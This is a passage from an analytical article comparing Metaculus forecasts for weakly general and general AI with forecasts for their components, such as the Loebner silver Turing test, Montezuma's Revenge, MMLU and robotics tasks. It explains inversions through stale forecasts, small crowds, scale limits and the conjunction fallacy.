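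The errors are also small when measured in time. The MMLU record rose from 67.5% to 86.4% in the year to June 2023, so Hypermind's 14-point miss amounts to about nine months. If the two APPS outcomes are a year apart, the 12-point miss amounts to three months. Publication delays shift dates in the opposite direction and can be longer, since question 5276 was still open 19 months after the first reported score of 90%. Errors of this size could produce or hide an inversion if two dates were within a year or two of each other, but in the summer of 2025 the general AI median was at least five years later than either benchmark's.

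## The Loebner silver Turing test

The first condition in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI is passing the type of Turing test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. Nobody ever won that medal and the contest no longer exists, so Metaculus has to judge what kind of test would have earned it. Metaculus has also had three separate questions about the silver test. One of them provides the clearest case in the surviving figures of a part being forecast later than the whole. In early 2025, its median was July 2031, while the median for weakly general AI was December 2026.

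### The contest and its medals

Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, created the contest, which ran every year from 1991 to 2019 according to Rahimov and colleagues. In 1998 Powers, in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*, listed three levels of award:

| Medal | Initial prize | What a program had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | $100,000 | Pass a version of the test with sound and images |
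| Silver | $25,000 | Pass an ordinary Turing test in text |
| Bronze | $2,000 | Win that year's contest |

Loebner added the sound and images because critics thought a text conversation was too shallow a test. They had some reason to think so, since the first winner had fooled half the judges, although only in a restricted contest where its chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". By 1998 half the judges were AI experts, and Powers expected that to stop anyone from winning silver with such tricks.

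Sources disagree about the pass mark. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program had to fool half the judges. One of the four judges in 2014, writing for Canterbury Christ Church University, wrote that it had to fool three out of four. Both are stricter than the threshold people often use for a Turing test, which is fooling about a third of judges, according to Rahimov and colleagues.

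*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a forum post, describes the 2018 final. Four judges, four programs and four people took part. In each of four rounds, each judge chatted with one program and one person for 25 minutes, so every program faced 100 minutes of questioning in total but only 25 from any one judge.

As the post points out, even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes lose. If each judge independently has a probability $p$ of mistaking the program for the person, it fools at least two of the four with probability

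$$1-(1-p)^4-4p(1-p)^3.$$

| Chance of fooling each judge | Fools at least two of four | Fools at least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% (perfect imitation) | 69% | 31% |
| 75% | 95% | 74% |

With the lower pass mark, a mediocre program would win silver by luck in about a quarter of finals. The composite requires the system to pass "reliably", so a single lucky final should not be enough.

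Real entrants were much worse than that. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records how the candidates for the last traditional final answered 20 set questions. When asked whether it consented to the conversation being recorded, a program called Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal that year, but according to the 2023 post, it was nowhere near good enough for silver.

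The 2019 contest was no longer a Turing test, because visitors knew they were talking to machines. It was part of a public event on AI and creativity, with 17 chatbots on show and workshops for more than 200 schoolchildren, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). In November 2020, BBC News' *Robot Bores* described the contest as defunct.

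### How Metaculus interprets the condition

The composite requires a test of the silver type, so a system can meet the condition without winning a medal. Metaculus administrators have said they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Their evidence was that judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. These questions ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, so the judges who used them probably knew what chatbots get wrong.

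The interpretation seems fair, and "reasonably well informed" describes the judges better than "expert" would. The 2014 panel had two computer scientists but also the television presenter James May.

This rules out the short tests with ordinary judges that GPT-4.5 and other models have passed. The length of the conversation is a smaller obstacle, because 25 minutes shared between a program and a person is not much longer than the 15-minute games that some of the same models have passed. The silver test is therefore harder than those experiments but easier than question 11861, which requires two hours with experts.

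*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the composite's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Judges who find a weakness can keep asking about it. According to the post, a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 could probably have passed for human on the 20 selection questions, which allowed no follow-up. But in its author's experience, even an inexperienced judge could usually identify the machine within two minutes of free questioning.

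That last claim is out of date, since the best models now fool most ordinary judges for five minutes. The post was right that a program can also give itself away by showing too much knowledge. Worswick's example was the population of Norway, for which "no idea" is a more human answer than the exact figure. The post predicted that fine-tuning, or perhaps just a good prompt, would solve this, and the persona prompts in later experiments largely did. It is still uncertain whether a model could fool informed judges who look for its weaknesses.

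When the post appeared in May 2023, the composite had a 25% chance of happening by July 2024, which the post's author found hard to imagine. A commenter suggested imagining that AI had taken over AI research by then, since such a system would soon be able to pass the test. The author replied that this was even harder to imagine, as GPT-5 would probably not be out before September 2024. No qualifying system had appeared by July 2024. That doesn't prove 25% was too high, but the author's doubts about the date were reasonable.

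With the contest gone, somebody would have to organise a silver-type test specially, unless a developer's credible statement settled the composite first.

### The medal forecast of 2031

Question 8025, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened on 24 September 2021 and closed on 14 March 2025. Its final forecast was later than the January 2025 forecast for Anthony's weakly general AI question at every quartile:

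| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, January 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 5 Oct 2029 |
| Silver medal (8025), final forecast | 24 May 2026 | Jul 2031 | Jun 2037 |
| Composite earlier by | 8 months | 4 years 7 months | 7 years 8 months |

The difference in probability is also large. The composite had a 75% chance of happening by 5 October 2029, while the medal had a chance of about 41%, estimated by interpolation. On the measure that Paleka and colleagues use, this inversion scores 0.12, about 12 times their threshold for a violation. The inversion could not be noise if both questions were about the same test and both forecasts were up to date.

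But the two forecasts don't contradict each other, because the composite doesn't require the medal. The contest was already defunct when question 8025 opened, so an AI could win silver only if somebody revived it. Both forecasts could be right if there was at least a 34% chance that, by October 2029, a weakly general system would exist and no program would have won the medal. Anyone who doubted that the contest would return should have put that chance much higher, close to the composite's 75%.

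But the forecasters on question 8025 do not seem to have reasoned this way. They gave only a 0.5% chance to a date after 2100, as though the contest were almost certain to come back and award the medal. They may not have known that it had ended. Or they may have expected Metaculus to cancel the question if the contest did not return, and so forecast when an AI would win if it did. In either case they were forecasting when AI would be good enough, which is nearly what the composite's condition is about. The end of the contest makes the two forecasts compatible, but it probably isn't why they differed.

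The age of the medal forecasts is a better explanation. Judging by The Decoder's figures for 2020 and 2022, the composite's median in September 2021 was probably in the 2040s, at least a decade after the medal's median of 2031. If the medal forecasts date from then, the medal's median came before the composite's when people made them, as it should.

There is good evidence that at least some of the medal forecasts date from September 2021. The final forecast still put 10.4% on dates before 20 October 2021, and nobody forecasting in 2024 had a reason to do that, because no program had won the medal. Even in September 2021 it was a strange forecast, since it gave a defunct contest a one-in-ten chance of awarding its medal within four weeks. But only five people forecast on the question, so one person's unusual forecast could explain the 10.4%. Under Metaculus's recency weights, the newest of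 five forecasts gets 32% of the total weight and the oldest still gets 9%.

Forecasts that old could easily still have been active in 2025. The scale for question 8025 ended in 2100. If the question was originally meant to stay open until then, Metaculus would by default have kept a forecast active for almost eight years (10% of the question's lifetime) without an update.

In the year to July 2023, the composite question's median forecast, from more than 1,500 forecasters, moved almost 17 years earlier, to January 2026. If the medal question's median was already July 2031, the composite's median went from later than the medal's to earlier during that year. The composite's lower quartile had made the same switch by May 2023, when it was July 2024.

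The passage of time alone should have made the medal forecast later. Removing the 10.4% of probability on dates that had already passed, and scaling up the rest, moves the median from July 2031 to about autumn 2032. News about AI should have moved it earlier by much more than that. If the five forecasters had moved their dates earlier by anything close to the 17 years that the composite forecast moved, their predicted date for the medal would already have passed.

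So the published dates were inverted, probably because forecasts from about 2021 appeared alongside forecasts from 2025. This could have happened without any individual forecaster being inconsistent. Metaculus resolved question 8025 as ambiguous in March 2025, presumably because there was no longer a contest to award the medal, so we can't tell from the outcome which date was better.

### The 60% forecast for 2026

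Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, question 73, is probably a closer match. The quotation marks in the title suggest that it is about the standard of the test rather than the medal, although its resolution criteria might still require the contest. In December 2024 it had 791 forecasters and showed a 60% chance, with the middle half of the forecasts between 40% and 75%.

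The composite's January 2025 quartiles imply about a 31% chance that it would be met before 1 January 2026. This is 29 points below the forecast for the silver test, which is consistent because the composite should be no more likely than any of its parts. The forecasts are also consistent if "by 2026" means by the end of that year, because the composite's chance by that date was still only about 50%.

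The two figures also show what forecasters expected from the other conditions. If every weakly general system must pass the silver test, then

$$P(\text{composite before 2026} \mid \text{silver test before 2026}) = \frac{31\%}{60\%} \approx 52\%.$$

In other words, if an AI passed the silver test before 2026, there was about an even chance that a single system would also have met all the other conditions by then. That is plausible, though perhaps a little optimistic.

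The 60% could be much older than the composite's 31%, which weakens the comparison. Question 73 had already closed when the December 2024 copy was made, and its closing date is unknown.

July 2023 is a harder test, because the composite's median was then January 2026, the earliest in any known reading. The composite gave a 50% chance by some day in January 2026, so question 73 had to be at about 48% or higher to agree with it, or at least 50% if the median was at the very start of the month. No copy of question 73 from July 2023 has been found. If the question had already closed, its forecast was 60%, about ten points above the minimum.

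If the Loebner question was still open in July 2023, its forecast could have been lower then than when it closed. An inversion at that time seems unlikely, because the forecast would have had to rise by more than ten points before closing, while the composite's forecasters were becoming less optimistic about 2026. It is still possible, since the two questions had different forecasters.

Metaculus had not resolved question 73 by December 2024, and no later copy gives the answer. If the answer is "no", there would be little reason to keep any of the composite's probability on dates before 2026. The main exception would be a system that nobody tested in time but whose developer could credibly say it would have passed.

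### From the silver test to AGI

The remaining question, number 4264, is Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), which is about the delay between that event and the arrival of an AGI system. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 1.33 years, or 16 months, with quartiles of 1.07 and 2.84 years. Only 41 people had forecast, so the newest forecast could carry about 9% of the weight.

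The surviving copies of question 4264 do not include its definition of AGI. The question opened on 7 May 2020, more than three months before the general AI question, so it cannot originally have used the general AI question's definition. It probably used the definition in the weakly general question, which was already open and originally described its system as an AGI.

The other forecasts support this guess. Subtracting 16 months from the median for each AGI question gives a rough date for the silver test:

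| AGI definition | Median for AGI | Implied date of silver test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, January 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2025 |
| General AI, February 2025 | Apr 2030 | Dec 2028 |

A median of August 2025 would give the silver test somewhat more than a 50% chance before 2026, which fits the 60% on question 73, while a median of December 2028 would give it a much lower chance. The medal forecast fits neither median. Adding 16 months to July 2031 gives AGI in November 2032, almost six years later than the weakly general AGI median as of January 2025.

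Medians do not really add or subtract, so these dates are only a guide. The lower limit for two events happening together is more rigorous. If the silver test had a 60% chance before 2026, and the delay had a 75% chance of being at most 2.84 years, then AGI had at least a

$$60\% + 75\% - 100\% = 35\%$$

chance by early November 2028. Interpolation gives weakly general AI about 67% by that date and general AI about 40%, using the same readings from early 2025. Both are above the limit, so the three forecasts are consistent under either definition.

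All this assumes that the 60% was still roughly current in early 2025. If question 73 closed in 2020 or 2021, the good fit with weakly general AI is a coincidence. The composite's median in those years was in the 2040s or later, which is hard to reconcile with the silver test probably being passed by 2026 and AGI following a year or two later.

The forecast for the delay is also oddly skewed. Its lower quartile is only three months below its median, while its upper quartile is 18 months above. This may be because the scale starts at one year, so forecasters who expected no delay could not enter that view properly.

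Under the weakly general definition, the delay could be zero, because the silver test is one of the four conditions. If it were the last to be met, the system that passed it could meet the full definition on the same day. The 2023 post's ranking of the conditions would suggest this outcome. A median delay of 16 months suggests instead that the forecasters expected another condition to take longer, or expected a wait before one system could meet all four.

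## Montezuma's Revenge, the last condition left

The weakly general AI question also requires a system to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. By early 2025, some people following the question thought this was the only condition left. One trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no because of the game and the "unified system" clause.

In the game, an explorer moves through the rooms of an underground pyramid, climbing ladders, jumping over skulls and collecting keys that open doors. The system has to explore all 24 rooms using only the screen image, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

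### Why the game was hard, and how programs beat it

Programs usually learn Atari games by reinforcement learning, trying moves more or less at random and repeating whatever earns points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross most of the first room to reach a key before earning any points, and one bad jump is fatal. Random moves almost never get that far. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reports that ordinary learning programs usually fail to leave the first room.

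One solution is to reward a program for exploring. In 2018 OpenAI gave its RND program a bonus for reaching situations it could not predict. The program beat the average human score and occasionally found all 24 rooms, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *31st October 2018* (Willison, 2018).

Stanley and Clune think such bonuses can lead a program to leave areas unexplored. Suppose it explores half of one maze and then wanders into another. By the time it finishes the second maze, it may have forgotten the unexplored half of the first, and it no longer gets a bonus for retracing the path that leads there.

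Their own program, Go-Explore, keeps a list of the places it has reached and how it got to each one. It picks a place from the list, returns to it, makes random moves from there and adds any new places to the list. Once it has found a good route, a neural network learns to follow that route reliably.

The resulting networks averaged 35,410 points, slightly more than human experts. In a second version, the researchers wrote code to read the explorer's position, the room, the level and the number of keys from the screen. That version reliably solved the first three levels. The later levels are almost identical to the third, so Stanley and Clune consider the whole game solved.

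Neither program met the condition. Both were more than a year old when the weakly general AI question opened in January 2020, and neither could take an exam or hold a conversation. Amer reports in *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games* that the algorithm later beat more Atari games and helped robots explore, but this is still far from the "unified" system the question requires.

They also trained for too long. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, and programs of that generation commonly trained on a billion or more. Go-Explore saved time by reloading earlier positions, which a person at an Atari cannot do. Without this, Go-Explore would have taken 45 times as long to solve the first level.

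After 2018, progress on the game slowed. In early 2021, forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) predicted that programs without game-specific knowledge would set a record of about 1.08 million points by February 2023. The actual record was 43,791 points, less than a third of the forecasters' lower quartile. Perhaps few researchers were still trying, since programs had already beaten the game with a little extra help.

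### General-purpose models and the Astra run

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an early attempt with a general-purpose system, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator. Operator had trouble seeing the screen, so the post's author gave it a much simpler platform game with graphics it could recognise.

Operator worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished only after the author told it to keep pressing the up key. The author concluded that Operator met the original intent of the Montezuma condition, while admitting that it was far from able to handle the real game's graphics and controls. That conclusion seems too generous, because the condition includes playing from the screen image, and Operator needed help from someone who could see that it was climbing.

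In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra, a much more capable general-purpose model, reportedly played the real game through its third level, which counts as finishing the game by Stanley and Clune's standard. But Astra paused to reason during the run, so it is doubtful whether the run counts as "real-time play".

The answer depends on whether Metaculus counts game time or real time. Suppose a model needs 18,000 moves of one second each and thinks for 20 seconds before each one. It would play for five hours of game time, but the run would take 105 hours. The word "equivalent" favours game time, since programs often run Atari games faster or slower than normal and the limit seems intended to restrict practice. On the other hand, pausing the game before every move gives the model an advantage that people playing on an Atari do not have.

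A second problem is that a player can finish level 1 without visiting all 24 of its rooms, so playing through the third level does not prove that Astra explored them all. This should be easy to fix by telling the model to visit the rest.

It is also unclear what counts as learning. Astra has probably read descriptions of the game, and may have known where the keys were before it started. The condition doesn't forbid this. Astra can evidently learn games it doesn't know, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public on unfamiliar games. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. That test counts actions, not time, so it doesn't penalise pauses either.

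### Have the other three conditions been met?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton who writes about AI, said that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports his claim, which names a different model for each condition:

| Condition | Model named | Problem with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test | GPT-4.5 | Its judges were ordinary people, and Metaculus expects informed ones |
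| 90% on robust Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | It scored about 78% on Winogrande |
| 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | The system must work from images of the pages |

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. GPT-3 got nearly 90% on the original set. Winogrande is a larger set, and its makers removed sentences that a program could solve from word associations alone. It is listed in the composite as an example of a robust version, and even GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, slightly below the required 90%. Newer models can almost certainly reach 90%.

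The SAT claim is stronger. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, well above the 600 that was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. Current models can interpret diagrams as well as text, so they should not have difficulty reading the exam from images. A separate Metaculus question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, closed with a forecast of 70% and was still awaiting resolution in December 2024, though Metaculus may just have been waiting for the deadline.

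One current model could probably do both the Winograd schemas and the SAT, so it is no longer very important that three models that each meet one condition do not make a unified system. The Turing test is a more serious gap, since no model is known to have passed one with informed judges. By the question's wording, two conditions were still unmet in February 2026.

*Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Mollick repeated the claim in March and added that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The median forecast in mid-2022 was October 2042, so the second claim can be true only if the forecast had already fallen a long way by ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

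### Question 5460: learning the game in 30 minutes

Metaculus also has question 5460, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of learning, while the composite allows 200 times as long. Question 5460 opened a year after the composite, so it may not be the "closely-related question" that the composite's text mentions.

| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
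|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma in 30 minutes (5460), December 2024 | 4 Aug 2024 | 27 Jul 2025 | 11 Oct 2026 |
| Weakly general AI, January 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 5 Oct 2029 |
| Montezuma in 30 minutes (5460), August 2025 | 27 Mar 2025 | 28 Feb 2026 | 27 Jun 2027 |
| Weakly general AI, August 2025 | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 |
| Weakly general AI, about 30 October 2025 | – | 17 Oct 2027 | – |
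| Montezuma in 30 minutes (5460), November 2025 | – | 29 Apr 2026 | – |

So forecasters expected the stricter version of the game task to be met before the composite. The consistency rule allows either order, because a system could take 50 hours to learn the game and still meet the composite, or a specialised program could learn it in 20 minutes and be useless at everything else.

If "learn to play" includes exploring all the rooms, any system that does so within question 5460's limit of 30 minutes also meets the composite's game condition, which allows just under 100 hours. The game condition must therefore be at least as likely as question 5460 by any date. In August 2025, that meant at least a 50% chance by 28 February 2026.

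Between December 2024 and November 2025, the median date for question 5460 moved nine months later. Forecasters kept expecting the result in roughly half a year. Only 62 people had forecast by November, so the most recent nine or so could carry half the weight in the median. Metaculus still listed the question as open then, and the median date, 29 April 2026, has since passed. There is no 2026 reading, so it is unclear whether the question has resolved.

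### What the forecasts imply if one part remains

If the other three conditions have been met, the composite's date is the date of the game condition plus any delay before a single system can do everything and somebody describes it publicly. In terms of probability,

$$F(t) = F_{\text{game}}(t) \times P(\text{one such system described by } t \mid \text{game condition met by } t).$$

A slow ruling by Metaculus should not delay this date, because the rules in Our World in Data's copy use the date when the system is first publicly described. But if developers don't test their systems on an old Atari game, the date can be later than when a system could first have met the condition.

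In August 2025, interpolation gives the forecast for Anthony's weakly general AI question a 28% chance by 28 February 2026. The game condition had at least a 50% chance by then, so the second factor in the formula was at most

$$\frac{28\%}{50\%} \approx 55\%.$$

Taken at face value, the forecasts gave at least a 45% chance that something else would still be missing even if an AI had learned the game. So either forecasters expected a delay in combining the abilities, or they did not think the other three conditions had been met.

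But this conclusion depends on old forecasts. In mid-August 2025, about 35% of the probability on question 5460 was on dates that had already passed. Removing it reduces the chance by 28 February 2026 from 50% to about 23%, below the composite's 28%. The two forecasts are still compatible, because the game condition can be more likely than question 5460, but they no longer show that anything else was delaying the composite. The corrected median for question 5460 would be early 2027, only about two months before the composite's published median.

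The composite question was still open in the newest listing on Metaculus. If that listing came after the Astra run, its 25% chance of a date before late September 2026 may partly reflect Astra. But even if all of it did, forecasters thought Astra was three times as likely not to have qualified as to have qualified.

The Astra run could also explain part of the composite's move to an earlier date after June. But the general AI median moved further, and that question doesn't involve a video game, so broader progress in AI was probably the main cause.

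## Why a composite gets forecast earlier than its parts

Each row below gives forecasts from about the same time, with the composite's first. If the component has a deadline instead of a date, both figures are probabilities.

| Composite | Component | Forecasts compared | Did the order hold? | Type of counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | Expert Turing test (11861) | Jun 2033, May 2029 (Oct 2025) | Yes | Near, stricter judges |
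| General AI | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 32%, 85% before 2030 (Oct 2025) | Yes | Near, stricter pass mark |
| General AI | LEGO parity with a child (404) | Jun 2033, Mar 2027 (autumn 2025) | Yes | Near, easier |
| General AI | New 5,000-piece LEGO set (Manifold) | Under 50%, 57% before 2030 (Mar 2026) | Yes | Near, no screws or glue |
| General AI | Building a computer (43263) | Feb 2033, Aug 2030 (Jun 2026) | Yes | Near, robot must be on sale |
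| General AI | Household robot | Jun 2033, Aug 2032 (autumn 2025) | Not at the lower quartile | Near, much broader |
| General AI | IKEA furniture (Manifold) | 37%, 40% by end of 2030 (Nov 2025) | Yes, narrowly | Near, robot must be on sale |
| General AI | MMLU exams (5276) | Jul 2032, Jul 2025 (summer 2025) | Yes | Near, may include the 75% floor |
| General AI | Competition-level coding (7398) | Jul 2032, Apr 2027 (summer 2025) | Yes | Near, harder problems |
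| General AI | 90% on introductory APPS (12268) | Under 25%, just over 50% before 2026 (early 2025) | Yes | Near, easier |
| Weakly general AI | Loebner silver medal (8025) | Dec 2026, Jul 2031 (early 2025) | No, at any quartile | Near, needs the contest |
| Weakly general AI | "Silver" Turing test (73) | 31%, 60% before 2026 (winter 2024–25) | Yes | Near, probably very close |
| Weakly general AI | Montezuma in 30 minutes (5460) | Apr 2027, Feb 2026 (Aug 2025) | Yes | Near, much less practice |

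The order held completely in 11 of the 13 pairs. No component is an exact counterpart, so even the medal inversion doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong. The newest general AI median, November 2030, would also be earlier than the household robot and IKEA market forecasts, but both of those are about a year older.

### Harder components and slower paperwork

Most of the components are harder than the AGI condition they resemble, so it can be legitimate to forecast AGI earlier than its components. The best example is the household robot, which has to be far more reliable than a robot that builds one model car.

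This may also be why that inversion appears only at the lower quartile. The lower quartile mostly reflects futures where AI advances quickly, in which a laboratory could demonstrate the car well before anyone had a dependable product. If progress is slow, the Turing test or the single-system clause could delay general AI longer than the car does.

The medal question was also harder because somebody had to revive the contest, though the forecasters seem to have ignored this. They had some reason to, since Metaculus administrators try to replace a question's defunct source with an equivalent, and a forecaster might have expected a successor contest to count.

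The rules for settling the questions can also reverse the order, because a developer's statement or a panel vote could settle general AI before the result needed to settle a component is published. But the general AI median was at least four years later than the medians for the Turing test, exam and competition coding questions, so there is no reversal to explain in these pairs. The rules would matter if a future general AI median were only a year or two earlier than a component's.

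### Crowds of very different sizes

About 1,900 people have forecast on general AI and only five forecast on the medal. Metaculus's recency weights make the difference in effective size smaller than that, but it is still large:

| Question | Forecasters | Weight of the newest forecast | Newest forecasts that carry half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | about 1,900 | 1% | about 60 |
| Expert Turing test | 175 | 4% | 17 |
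| MMLU exams | 86 | 6% | 11 |
| Montezuma in 30 minutes | 62 | 7% | 9 |
| Building a computer | 19 | 14% | 5 |
| Loebner medal | 5 | 32% | 2 |

These figures assume that nobody has withdrawn.

When few people forecast a component, its date is noisy. The noise can move the date in either direction, but the consistency rule compares the composite with its latest part, so noise is more likely to create an inversion. Suppose the true median for each of four parts is the start of 2030, and each published median has a random error with a standard deviation of one year. On average, the latest of the four published medians will be about a year too late. A composite correctly forecast for mid-2030 would then seem to come about half a year before its latest part.

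The two silver Turing test questions show how much the crowd can matter. Both were about almost the same achievement, and both can be compared with weakly general AI in the winter of 2024–25. The 791 forecasters on one question expected the achievement well before weakly general AI, while the five on the other expected it more than four years after. A small crowd doesn't always produce an inversion, though, since the 19 forecasters on the computer question also expected the part before the composite.

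The forecasts may also differ because each question attracts people with different ideas about AI, as a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested. Some of these people may not know that the related questions exist. Another commenter suspected that the average forecaster gets worse as a crowd grows. If so, the larger crowds on composite questions don't necessarily make those forecasts more reliable than the component ones, and either could be wrong when the two disagree.

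### Forecasts that few people update

A simpler explanation in the same discussion is that keeping every forecast up to date is difficult and people forget, which affects the components more than the composites. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for general AI was 1 January 2032, based on 1,437 forecasters. By February 2025, 62 more forecasters had joined and the median was almost 21 months earlier. The newcomers could have had up to 56% of the weight in the median if nobody else updated after them.

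By contrast, Metaculus' MMLU question gained no forecasters between March and July 2025, and its expert Turing test question gained only one between September and October. In August 2025, the forecast date for an AI learning Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes was 28 February 2026. In late October, *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024), a Metaculus question about another video game, had the same forecast date.

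Old forecasts can create an inversion when the composite moves earlier, because its date can become earlier than that of a component nobody has updated. They can also hide one, since the gap widens if the composite moves later, and the pair then looks more consistent than it should. The general AI median moved more than three years later during 2025, and most of the readings in the first table come from that year, so they were rather favourable to consistency. The summer of 2026, when the median moved 27 months earlier, would have been a much better time to look for inversions.

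The medal inversion fits this explanation best. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives Metaculus's medians for 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. If the medal median was already 2031, the forecast for weakly general AI was earlier than the medal forecast a month before ChatGPT came out.

The composite's starting point is less clear. The Decoder's figure for mid-2022 was October 2042, but a team of forecasters quoted by Hadshar wrote in 2022 that the median had moved six years closer that year. That would put it in the mid-2030s at the start of 2022. Both starting points are later than 2031, so the explanation is consistent with either.

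Public criticism doesn't seem to correct such problems quickly. On the forum post *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a commenter was puzzled that Metaculus put general AI 11 years after weakly general AI, but superintelligence about 10 months after the first AGI. Another replied that people had pointed this out at least twice before. The mismatch has since shrunk. In October 2025, the medians for the two AGI questions were 68 months apart, while the forecast on the separate question about the gap was 32.8 months. In Metaculus's newest listing, the figures are 38 and 28.1 months. The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so the remaining mismatch of 10 months is unremarkable.

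### Scales that end in different years

Metaculus questions also have very different time scales, and forecasters put hardly any probability past the end of them:

| Question | End of scale | Probability after the end | Default life of an unchanged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma in 30 minutes | end of 2034 | 0.5% | 17 months |
| MMLU exams | end of 2039 | 0.9% | 2 years |
| Competition-level coding | 2081 | 0.4% | 6 years |
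| Loebner medal | 2100 | 0.5% | almost 8 years, if it was due to close then |
| General AI, before the change to 2080 | 2199 | 1.4% | 18 years |
| Weakly general AI | 2200 | 1.0% | 18 years |

Forecasters put about 1% probability on dates past the end of the scale, whether it ends in 2034 or 2200. They apparently work within whatever scale they see.

A short scale can therefore make a component's date too early, especially at the upper quartile. Suppose the Montezuma forecast should have included a 10% chance of a date after 2034, when the scale ends. If the rest of the forecast follows a bell curve, moving that much probability past 2034 would make the August 2025 upper quartile about seven months later and the median about three.

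This distortion hides inversions more often than it creates them, because the component scales mostly end before the composite's. It also can't explain the medal inversion, since the medal's scale ended a century before the composite's, which should have made the medal's dates too early rather than too late.

How long a question runs matters more because it determines how long an old forecast counts. A 2021 forecast on the Montezuma question would have expired long ago, but one on the competition coding question could still count in early 2027.

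### Forecasting the label

Some users may be forecasting AGI as they imagine it and ignoring the listed conditions. In an argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, when the medians were about 2027 and 2032, one person called those dates highly unreasonable given the resolution criteria. This person said that a judge could identify any current chatbot by asking it to break its terms of service, and that no laboratory was likely to show that its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The same person called going by one's feelings about AGI on a forecasting site a sign of "epistemic rot".

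The other blamed the questions, whose conditions match neither the usual idea of AGI nor anything else of obvious importance, so it is unclear what people are forecasting. All the tasks are short, and a system could do every one of them but be unable to handle the long projects that make up most office work. Somebody could therefore think that full automation was decades away and still expect the questions to resolve within a few years. An AI could also automate all office work without meeting the conditions, because it might be unable to control a robot.

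The second person had the better argument about the dates. Metaculus has since dropped the SAT limit, and developers could train a model not to refuse. But the complaint about forecasters may still be right. In an older discussion on the same forum, one user expected forecasters to give quite a lot of weight to the exact wording, and another thought most Metaculus users were used to noticing where a question's wording differs from its intent.

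In October 2025, the page for Anthony's weakly general AI question listed factors that users thought would make the date earlier or later. They included a Chinese war over Taiwan, agents that could reliably complete more than 50 steps, limits on chip exports and an AI becoming an art student in Vienna. None mentioned the Turing test, Winograd schemas, the SAT or the video game. But the most popular factor had only 27 votes, and some entries were jokes.

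A question listed beside Barnett's question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet provides evidence on the other side. Its 2,700 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, while interpolation gives about 64% for general AI by the same date. Parity with humans sounds at least as demanding as general AI, so people who went only by the names should not have rated parity so much more likely. Many of them must have read past the names, unless the two crowds held very different views.

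If users do forecast the label, the effect on the order depends on what they picture. Users who imagine AGI as a replacement for all workers will forecast the composite too late, which hides inversions. Those who imagine a brilliant chatbot may forget about the model car and forecast the composite too early. Inversions would then appear mainly against the robot questions, where the margins are smallest. But the harder wording of those questions also explains this pattern, so it doesn't show that anyone forgot the car.

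### The conjunction fallacy

People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists have shown that people make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when they forecast.

In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. For each event, some students saw only the outcome, and others saw it with a possible cause. That July, the psychologists ran a similar experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

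| Outcome in 1983 | Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a California earthquake |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |

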